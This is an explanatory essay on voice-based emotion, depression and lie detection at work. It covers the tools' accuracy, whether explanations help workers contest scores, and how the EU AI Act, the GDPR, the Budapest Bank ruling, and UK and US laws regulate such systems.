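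In 2025 Alexa Mazur and colleagues evaluated a tool from the company Kintsugi that looks for signs of moderate to severe depression in about 25 seconds of speech. It detected 71% of the people who met the threshold on a standard questionnaire and correctly cleared 74% of those who didn't. If 10 of 100 call-centre workers were depressed, the tool would flag about 7 of them, along with about 24 colleagues who weren't depressed. That might be acceptable if a doctor followed up every result in private, but an employer who saw the list would wrongly suspect 24 people of being depressed and learn about the depression of another 7.

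It is hard to keep only the emotion in a recording and discard the rest. Lin and colleagues explain that speech mixes words, identity, accent and emotion in a single signal, so there is no separate part to delete the way a name can be deleted from a text or a face from a photograph. Explanations can make matters worse, and the more faithful and detailed they are, the more they could reveal. For example, "Sad, because of a flat pitch and long pauses" gives the supervisor details of the worker's voice that are also possible signs of illness.

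Developers can restrict what a model will infer. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o uses the term "ungrounded inference" for guesses about a speaker that the sound can't support, such as race, occupation, religious beliefs or intelligence. Accent and nationality come under "sensitive trait attribution", because a recording could plausibly reveal them. OpenAI trained the model to refuse ungrounded inferences and to hedge its answers about accent, for example by saying that someone "sounds" British. The share of appropriate responses in its tests rose from 60% to 84%.

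The card doesn't include emotion among its examples in either category. By the same reasoning, "this voice would sound angry to most listeners" resembles a judgement about accent, since other people can listen and check. "This person feels angry" is much closer to an ungrounded inference, because a short recording is weak evidence of what the speaker feels. Newer systems don't generally refuse to label emotions. Debaupte and colleagues got labels from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, among others, although they asked about expressed emotion rather than feelings.

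### Lie detection by voice

Since the early 1970s, companies have sold machines that they claim can detect lies or stress in the voice. The first ones were supposed to detect tiny tremors in the speech muscles, which stress was said to suppress. In the late 1990s the Israeli company Nemesysco introduced layered voice analysis, which it said could detect a wider range of mental states, including deception.

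Two phoneticians working in Sweden, Anders Eriksson and Francisco Lacerda, examined the method's patent in a 2007 article. A digital recording is a long list of numbers, and the program counts two kinds of pattern in it. A "thorn" is a number higher or lower than both its neighbours, such as the 7 in 4, 7, 3. A "plateau" is a run of nearly equal numbers, such as 5, 5, 5. The program converts the counts into judgements about the speaker's state of mind.

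Eriksson and Lacerda objected that these counts depend largely on how the equipment digitises the sound. For example, the values 5.2, 4.9, 5.1 contain a thorn, but equipment that rounds to whole numbers would store the same sound as 5, 5, 5, which is a plateau. They concluded that the method had no scientific basis. The publisher removed the article from its website after Nemesysco complained that it was defamatory, but the removal didn't answer the technical objection.

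A device based on a poor theory could still work, so the method also needed a practical test. Researchers funded by the US National Institute of Justice asked people recently arrested in Oklahoma about their drug use and checked their answers with urine tests. On average, layered voice analysis and a rival program detected 15% of the lies and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the truthful answers. If 10 of every 100 insurance claimants lied, software with these rates would catch one or two of them and flag about eight honest people.

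The Oklahoma researchers also found that only 14% of the people they questioned lied about recent drug use, compared with 40% in earlier research without the software. People may lie less when they believe a machine will catch them, so an organisation that uses the software could see less dishonesty and conclude that the software works, even though a convincing fake would have the same effect.

In 2007, British councils began trying the software on people claiming benefits. Callers it rated low-risk could have their claims processed faster, while others faced more questions. The Department for Work and Pensions ended the trials in 2010, after concluding that the evidence didn't show the method worked consistently or gave value for money. By then, some honest claimants had presumably faced extra questions because of how they sounded on the phone.

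Layered voice analysis is still on sale. In a press release, *Turning talk into actionable data* (2026), the South African reseller iOCO promotes it for call centres, recruitment and insurance claims. iOCO says the product is not a lie detector, since no infallible one exists, but also says that it "identifies dishonest applicants". It reports that about a quarter of the insurance claims tested show potential fraud or dishonesty. Without an independent check of those insurance claims, this figure is only the rate at which the software flags them.

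The press release also reports that workers hired with the software's help had 50% less absenteeism after six months than a group hired in the normal way. This comparison does use a measurable outcome, but iOCO doesn't give the size of the groups or explain how it assigned people to them, so the difference could come from chance or from the assignment. Applicants who knew about the test might also have been more candid about how long they planned to stay. iOCO advises clients to investigate flagged applicants further rather than reject them automatically. This limits the harm from a false alarm but still puts an innocent applicant under suspicion.

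### Where could voice analysis help?

The best case for voice analysis comes from medicine, where people may want the result and doctors can often check it in other ways. *Automatic and perceptual discrimination between dysarthria, apraxia of speech, and neurotypical speech* (Kodrasi, Pernon and colleagues, 2020) found that software was more accurate than speech and language pathologists judging by ear at distinguishing dysarthria, apraxia of speech (a difficulty in planning the movements of speech) and typical speech. A tool like this could support a diagnosis.

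Emotion is harder to infer, even in a clinic. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) tested three systems on 65 clips of real consultations. They recognised more than 84% of the neutral clips but missed most or all of the anger, fear and surprise, so a doctor could not rely on them to detect a patient's fear.

The same study includes a measure that could easily give a buyer a better impression of the systems. They labelled 55% to 62% of the clips correctly, but their "per-class accuracy" was 85% to 87%. This measure treats each clip as six yes-or-no questions, one for each emotion. If software labels an angry clip neutral, it gets the questions about anger and neutrality wrong but the other four right, because the clip isn't sad, happy, fearful or surprised. So software that mislabels 45% of the clips gets 0.45 × 2/6,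 or 15%, of the questions wrong, and scores 85%.

The systems also did much worse for patients, the people the clinic exists to treat, than for their relatives. Accuracy, weighted to give rare emotions more influence, was 11% to 13% for patients and 38% to 39% for relatives. These percentages are very rough because there were only 65 clips in total, so the difference may not be real.

Accessibility is another promising use. *Empowering Dysarthric Speech* describes a system that reconstructs what a person with dysarthria is trying to say and adds an emotion label. It currently takes the emotion from the text, so it doesn't rely on a voice that lacks the usual cues. A speaker who chose to use such a system could correct a wrong label by telling the listener, "No, I'm joking," whereas the worker in the call centre may never see the label. Fournier and colleagues also cite a study in which older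 people in care homes found robots more engaging when the robots responded to their emotions.

People may not welcome the technology even when it is meant to help them. Wong and colleagues cite a survey in which only 49% of people seeking help supported the use of software to predict mental health risks. They propose that researchers match their data to its intended use, or choose a use that suits the data, such as studying how television dramas portray emotion. An error in such a study would not affect anyone's pay.

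### Do explanations help people challenge a score?

In principle, a worker who knows why the software labeled a voice "angry" can point out a mistake. But people tend to believe software that seems to understand emotion. In 2017 Aaron Springer, Victoria Hollis and Steve Whittaker had people try a program that supposedly rated how positive or negative their writing was. The ratings were random, yet many users found ways to make sense of them and trusted the program. A supervisor judging someone else's feelings has even less reason to notice that a score is meaningless, because these users at least knew what they had felt when they wrote.

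Explanations can add to this trust. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people make decisions with advice from a program, in tasks that included judging whether a written review was positive. Explanations made people more likely to accept the program's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The tasks involved text, and the decisions didn't affect the pay of anyone being judged. But there is no obvious reason to expect a supervisor to be more skeptical of a fluent explanation about a worker's voice, particularly one that matches the common belief that angry people are loud.

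Being able to challenge a decision seems to matter more to the people judged than getting an explanation. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 267 people and an imaginary loan application. Explanations made people feel better informed, and being able to contest the decision made the process seem fairer. Adding human oversight had no detectable effect. Pannini and Benassi found that call centre workers felt less negative about sentiment analysis where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. Employers who allow challenges may also treat their staff better in other ways, so the right to challenge may not be the whole cause.

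Neither study shows that people overturned wrong decisions. A process can feel fair without correcting many errors. Pannini and Benassi report that many managers understand little about how the algorithms behind the evaluations work, and a manager who can't tell what a score depends on may defer to it.

The harm also depends on what the employer does with the score. Partnership on AI's *Major Themes and Findings* contrasts employers who used automatic call assessments only for coaching with others who fed them into performance evaluations. Workers who received the feedback as coaching could put it in context and adopt the suggestions that made sense, but evaluations often lacked that context. A worker who reads "your voice was loud" in private can remember that a drill was running outside and ignore the comment. If the comment appears in an annual review, the worker may have to prove months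 later that the drill was running.

An explanation can make a wrong label harder to dispute. Suppose a worker speaks loudly because the customer is hard of hearing, and the software labels the worker "angry, because the voice is loud and high-pitched". When the worker denies being angry, the supervisor replays the call, hears a loud, high-pitched voice, and decides the software was right. The explanation has shifted the argument from how the worker felt to how the worker sounded, and the worker will lose because the recording matches the explanation. To have a fair chance, the worker needs to be able to argue that a loud voice isn't good evidence of anger, and the supervisor needs the authority to change the score.

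## What does the law ask of these systems and their explanations?

Whether the worker can make that argument depends partly on where the call centre is. An employer in the European Union generally may not use software to label a worker's voice "angry". In the UK and the United States, general laws on privacy and monitoring set looser limits.

### What counts as emotion recognition

The main EU law is the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). It bans a few uses of AI, imposes duties on others it classes as high-risk, and requires notice for some. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data.

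The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue. They also exclude detecting a raised voice or a whisper, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. So software that showed the supervisor only "loud and high-pitched" would fall outside the definition unless it also showed "angry".

The definition doesn't distinguish felt from perceived emotion. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, also apply it to a finding that someone is showing "an angry attitude". A company therefore probably couldn't avoid the rules by changing the label to "customers would hear anger", although that claim would be easier to defend.

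Biometric data are personal data that come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission includes voice and typing rhythm, but not the content of written text. The call-centre software therefore uses biometric data if it analyses the sound of "I'll check that again for you", but probably not if it receives only a transcript.

Distinguishing between voices and transcripts is strange if the aim is to stop employers from inferring people's feelings. When Texan students talked about their lives, their words predicted their reported feelings more than twice as well as standard prosodic measures did. An employer could switch from analysing voices to analysing transcripts and possibly learn more about how employees feel.

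The line is also hard to apply to an audio language model, which may receive the sound but base its answer on the words. A provider could argue that such a model doesn't infer emotion from the voice, and could support this with intervention tests. But if the model writes "because the voice is loud", the provider's own records will contain evidence against that argument, even if the explanation is unfaithful.

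Lawyers also disagree about the meaning of "biometric data". The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses the term only for data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits this condition, but under recital 14 the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* warns that the narrower GDPR meaning would leave many emotion recognition systems outside the ban. The Commission prefers the broader meaning. Recital 14 also gives some support to that reading, because it lists recognising emotions and identifying people as separate uses of biometric data.

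### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, a date that Marassi (2025), in *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, calls a "significant milestone" for workers' rights. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

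One justification is scientific. Recital 44 expresses "serious concerns" about the basis of these systems and lists three shortcomings: "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". Lack of specificity means that the same expression can accompany different emotions, as when both anger and delight make a voice loud. The Commission supports these doubts with an article about the 2019 review of facial expressions, so its evidence, like much of the sceptics' case, comes from research on faces. The other justification is the imbalance of power between employers and workers, which would still apply if the software were accurate.

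The Commission says a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, an example from Boyd and Andalibi's study of patents. The ban also covers job applicants and people on probation. But a call centre may track its customers' anger or impatience, for instance to help employees cope with angry callers.

The ban on inferring workers' emotions is hard to apply to call centres because the worker and the customer are on the same recording. The Commission considers a system aimed at other people lawful even if it sometimes picks up employees' emotions, provided that assessing employees isn't its main objective. It expects whoever uses the system to make sure that employees don't suffer as a result. Analysing each speaker's channel separately would help, but a call centre could still score only the customers' anger and cut the bonus of any worker whose customers often sound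 angry. The worker would then lose money because of an emotion score, but the ban wouldn't obviously apply because the call centre hadn't inferred the worker's own emotions.

The Commission also allows emotion recognition for a worker's personal training, provided that the results don't reach human resources staff and have no effect on the working relationship. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) objects that this exemption appears nowhere in the Act. Because the guidelines aren't binding, a call centre that relied on the exemption could still lose in court.

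The Commission reads the Act's two exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices, and "safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer may measure stress in someone who handles dangerous chemicals if the stress creates a specific danger, but may not reuse the result to judge performance. Software that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions is also allowed, but software that looks for burnout or depression in the workforce is not. An employer therefore couldn't defend a voice test for depression as general concern for wellbeing.

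A separate ban stops companies from using biometric data to work out an individual's race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexuality. One of the Commission's examples is a system that claims to deduce a person's race from their voice. The list does not include age or health.

### Duties for uses that remain lawful

Emotion recognition outside work and education, including analysis of customers' voices, is high-risk under Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses. The same annex lists software that monitors and evaluates workers' performance, so a transcript-based system that falls outside the ban would usually still be high-risk.

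Recruitment is on the list too. *Fireflies launches Voice Agents for screening, sales and support calls* (Stan, 2026) describes software that interviews applicants and produces a scorecard as soon as the call ends. The ban would already apply if such a scorecard rated an applicant's enthusiasm from tone of voice, whereas the high-risk duties would apply later if it rated only the answers.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their training data, document how the system works, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and make human oversight possible. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before they use such a system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. These are the dates after the change:

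| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Notice to people exposed to emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules will cover a system that a company puts into service before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. A private call centre could install customer-emotion software in November 2027 and avoid the duties for years by not making significant changes to the design. Public authorities, however, must make their systems comply by August 2030.

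The duty to give notice is already in force, but it requires little. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of answers to common questions, explains that organisations must tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating, whether it works live or on recordings, but don't have to state its purpose. "We use emotion recognition on this call" would presumably be enough, though it wouldn't tell a customer what the software predicts or what happens to callers it labels angry. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* also points out that giving notice doesn't make a banned use lawful.

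### The Hungarian bank

Data protection law applied to voice analysis before the AI Act existed. On 8 February 2022, Hungary's data protection authority ruled against Budapest Bank, which recorded all its customer service calls. According to the authority's summary in the European Data Protection Board's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), software searched the new recordings every night for keywords and estimated each customer's emotional state. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees used the ranking to decide whom to call back. The bank kept the results for 45 days.

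The bank used the analysis to find unhappy customers to call, and justified it under the GDPR's "legitimate interests" ground, which requires a company to weigh its interests against those of the people affected. The authority found that the bank hadn't done this properly. It hadn't told customers about the analysis or given them a technical means of objecting to it. In its impact assessment, the bank had recognised a high risk to people's rights, but it hadn't put the safeguards it described into practice. The authority added that results produced by AI are hard to confirm and may be biased.

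The bank also used the results to rate its call-handling staff, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority wanted the bank to weigh interests separately for employees, because their subordinate position makes them vulnerable. The authority treated the data as ordinary personal data, not specially protected biometric data, so it found against the bank without ruling on the disputed definition of biometric data.

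The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and fined it 250 million forints, roughly €650,000 to €700,000. The authority didn't have to prove that the software misjudged anyone. Giving a faithful reason beside each customer's name wouldn't have helped the bank, because the customers didn't know the list existed.

### Britain and the United States

The UK has no AI-specific legislation and relies on general principles that each sector's regulator applies, as Pannini and Benassi explain. Employers often consult workers' representatives only after deciding to adopt the software. In October 2022 the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations about emotion analysis but did not ban it. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said the office had yet to see such technology meet data protection requirements. A British call centre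 that wants to score workers' voices must still find a lawful basis, assess the risks and tell the workers, much as Budapest Bank should have done for its customers.

Several American statutes apply to voices, some of them much older than audio language models. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting a person's "voiceprint". People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, so a negligent employer with 500 workers in the state could owe $500,000. But the statute doesn't define "voiceprint", which usually means a pattern that can identify a speaker. An employer could argue that measuring loudness and pitch to detect anger doesn't create one.

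The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors, including voice stress analysers, on workers or applicants. It covers devices used to judge whether someone is honest, so the same voice measurement could be illegal if the software labels a worker "deceptive" but fall outside this law if the label is "stressed". California requires written consent before anyone analyses voice stress to judge whether a statement is true.

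Other states' rules concern monitoring in general. New York, for example, requires private employers to give new employees written notice if they monitor phone calls, email or internet use. A worker there would learn that the employer monitors calls, but not necessarily that software scores the emotional tone of those calls.

### Would a faithful explanation be enough?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

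It is unclear how useful the Article 86 right to an explanation is today. *Article 113* of the Act set a general starting date of 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus didn't postpone Article 86. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so an employer could argue that it doesn't have to explain anything before then. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) leave Article 86 to separate guidance that the Commission is still preparing.

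Suppose a call centre in Dublin scores transcripts in 2028 and cuts a worker's bonus based on the scores. The centre might explain, "Your average score was 54, the target was 60, and the score decides a quarter of the bonus." This describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so it might well satisfy Article 86. The worker still wouldn't know why any sentence got a low score, or whether the score measures anything that should affect a bonus.

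The GDPR comes closer to requiring faithfulness. It entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in the case of an Austrian customer refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The company can't meet this requirement just by handing over a complex formula, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

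On this standard, a plausible explanation about loudness would fail if the software had used the words spoken. The court's suggestion about different data also resembles an intervention test, with explanations such as "With your usual loudness, the label would have been neutral." The right covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so a call centre can reply that a supervisor makes the final decision. That reply is weaker if the supervisor almost always follows the score. In 2023 the same court treated a credit score as an automated decision where lenders drew strongly on it.

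A company could satisfy the duty to explain by giving a faithful account of an invalid inference. For example, if its software labels every loud voice angry, the company can say so. The duty mainly concerns faithfulness, one of the four questions about an explanation. Other rules, such as the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, cover whether loudness is evidence of anger.

From December 2027, high-risk systems must also be appropriately accurate, but a provider can measure accuracy only against some set of labels. If those labels are strangers' votes on the emotion they hear, software that predicts the votes well could score highly even if it is a poor guide to what customers feel. To prevent this, the law would have to make providers state what their software is meant to predict, and no provision explicitly does so.

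Several provisions of the EU AI Act come close to requiring providers to say what their emotion labels measure. Providers must describe a "clear and unambiguous" intended purpose, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. "Detecting anger in customers' voices" could mean detecting anger that customers feel or anger that listeners perceive, even though it sounds clear. Article 10 goes further and requires providers to consider their assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent". Read strictly, that would oblige a provider to record that its labels are listeners' votes. These records are mainly for regulators, and neither the worker nor the customer has a general right to see them.

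The UK regulator's guidance on AI advises organisations to mark inferences in their records as statistically informed guesses rather than facts, and to record where they came from. A call centre that followed this advice might mark "angry" as a software estimate based on strangers' judgements of emotion in podcasts.

### Ban it, regulate it by use, or rely on general law?

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor wanted a much wider ban than the EU adopted. They called the use of AI to infer people's emotions "highly undesirable" and proposed exceptions only for well-specified uses such as health and research. A ban is easy to understand, and it spares people having to disprove a score. It also addresses the harm of accurate monitoring, which no accuracy requirement can do. But it would stop some uses that people want, such as a customer choosing an app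 that comments on their tone before a difficult call.

Regulating by use avoids that problem, since an employer can use the same software to help an autistic employee or to punish a tired one. But it also leads to disputes over which uses the law covers. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the workplace ban covers a meeting-transcription tool that infers emotions only as a secondary function.

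Others would rely on general law. The Budapest Bank case supports them, because the authority stopped the bank under the GDPR without needing a special definition of emotion recognition. Special rules can also be a burden, and the EU postponed its own partly because compliance was harder than expected. But the investigation covered more than three years of calls, from May 2018 to September 2021, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022). The authority learned of the analysis only through another case. People who don't know that software is scoring their voices can't complain about it, so authorities may enforce general law late or not at all.

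When employers use these systems to judge workers, the case for the ban is stronger than the case against it, because the evidence that a voice reveals what one person feels on one call is weak and a worker can't easily refuse. The ban's main defect is that it depends on the kind of data rather than on what the employer does with the result. If a worker loses part of a bonus because software labeled a sentence "angry", the harm is the same whether the software analyzed a recording or a transcript.
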